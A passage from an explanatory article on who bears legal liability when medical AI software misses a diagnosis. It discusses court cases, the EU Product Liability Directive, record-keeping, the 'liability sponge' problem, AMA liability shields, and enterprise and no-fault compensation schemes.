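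Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. But the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading helped her defence but not the patient. Hospitals would need separate evidence that reading twice also catches more bleeds.

These experiments show how people react to short written cases. Real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and have to agree on a verdict, and in England a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury.

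### What courts have decided

Courts have not settled whether a doctor is negligent for following or overriding medical AI. Berz bases her argument on English cases about other matters, such as electroconvulsive therapy and noise at work.

A patient in Alabama died after being screened for heart abnormalities with a software tool, and the family sued. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could avoid liability through a contract term the patient never saw, even if the doctor had no way to check the software.

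Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI in general, so medical cases may turn out differently.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against developers. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A developer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and its contract with the hospital can't remove its liability to the patient. Compensation can cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and, in some cases, lost data.

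The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Suppose the man with the bleed sues the developer. Madeira and colleagues describe the steps:

1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as an expert's report that the bleed was large and the software marked nothing.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits. This might include its test results and reports of similar failures.
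3. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court may presume that the software was defective. It may also do so in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
4. Once he has established a defect of a kind likely to cause such an injury, the court may presume that it did.

The developer can try to rebut these presumptions, and the man still has to prove that he was injured. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect. If the software finds 95% of bleeds, as the developer said it would, it still misses one in 20. The man would have a better case if the software missed far more than that, or if it did badly on patients like him and the developer gave no warning.

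The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It is unclear how many have done so. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

Good software doesn't become defective because a hospital uses it badly, for example by not training its staff. The man would then need to prove the hospital's negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have given patients access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that a breach of duty had caused the harm. But the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement.

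### Missing records and opaque software

In a negligence claim, the man must prove his case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely to be true than not. He first has to find out what the software showed and what the radiologist did about it. The hospital and the developer hold that information.

English courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it. Berz doubts this inference will help much with AI, because even well-tested software makes mistakes and several organisations may share control of it.

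She puts more hope in adverse inferences, in which a court counts missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. In a 2010 case, an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. But in a 2012 medical case, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

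By the same reasoning, if a hospital deletes software logs it should have kept, a court may be more willing to believe the patient. A legal duty to keep logs, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would strengthen the patient's argument, but the court would still not have to reverse the burden of proof.

Berz extends the argument to software whose workings nobody can explain, saying that its users may not be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to that fact. This is less convincing when the hospital has kept every record it could, because there was never an explanation for it to lose or conceal. A court could still ask whether the hospital should have used such software without better testing, but that question concerns the hospital's care, not missing evidence.

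Good records can protect doctors too. Madeira and colleagues want clinicians to write down why they followed or overrode AI in high-stakes decisions. Rattan (2025) reports in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal claims, has a framework for recording AI-assisted decisions. A short note such as "mark matches calcium deposit on last year's scan" would help a court far more than a ticked box.

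### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that installs software because it outperforms doctors. The clinic reduces its doctors to "controllers" of the software's output and gives them more patients. This puts them in much the same position as the radiologist approving 100 reports an hour, and most simply accept each result.

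If the software then harms someone, the decision is formally the doctor's. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Hwang for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes. The doctor may bear more of the liability than her part in the decision deserves, which partly shields the developer and the clinic that designed the work. In the Alabama case, for example, the doctors' formal authority protected the developer.

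Negligence law arguably deals with this already, because it requires only what a reasonable doctor could do in the circumstances. A court might still find that a reasonable doctor would have refused to approve results at that pace. An employed doctor may not have to pay the damages herself, but a finding of negligence can harm her career.

Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training doctors and giving them enough time to evaluate the AI's output. These measures help only when the doctor can detect the error, so they would not help with the bleed that no radiologist could see.

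### Shields, shared liability and compensation funds

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. It wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to be responsible for harmful errors.

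A shield would be fair to the radiologist who approved a result she couldn't check. It is harder to justify if she could have seen the bleed but didn't look properly, and "used as intended" might cover that case too. The shield could also leave the patient with nobody to sue if a contract protects the developer, as in Alabama. The association seems aware of this danger. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its October framework targets indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses. Such a clause might make a hospital pay for a developer's mistake. The Cicero Institute's model bill for licensing AI providers also contains liability protections. If these covered the company, a patient treated without a doctor could have even less chance of compensation.

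Madeira and colleagues prefer dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm. Developers would answer for design and misleading claims, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for their judgement about the patient. This matches the different faults in the four versions of the case, but the patient may have to sue three parties who blame one another.

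The rules on who pays can matter as much as how the court divides responsibility. Suppose the man wins £1 million, and the court puts 50% of the responsibility on the hospital, 30% on the developer and 20% on the radiologist. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the man loses £300,000. If they are jointly liable, he can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

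A simpler approach is enterprise liability, which makes an organisation answer for everything done in its service. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan, whom Berz cites, proposes something similar for England. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their staff's negligence, and Morgan proposes a statute that would extend it to AI. If the hospital were liable, the man could sue it without first finding out whether the software or the radiologist was to blame. The hospital would also have a strong reason to test the software and give staff enough time. But small hospitals might not be able to afford the insurance, and they have little power over how developers design the software.

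Under a no-fault scheme, an insurer or public fund would compensate the man without proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way. He would still need to show that the treatment harmed him, which can be difficult when a stroke might have disabled him anyway. Madeira and colleagues warn that hospitals and developers may take less care if the fund always pays, unless regulators enforce safety rules and the fund can recover money from those at fault. Berz would consider such schemes only in defined areas where it is not feasible to work out who was responsible.

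The patient whose bleed no radiologist could see would be better served by a no-fault fund or enterprise liability than by a liability shield alone, which protects the doctor without compensating the patient. A legislature could combine these approaches by protecting doctors who had no real chance to catch an error, making the hospital pay the patient, and letting the hospital recover the money from the developer if the software was defective. Doctors would still be liable for careless readings of scans they could have checked.
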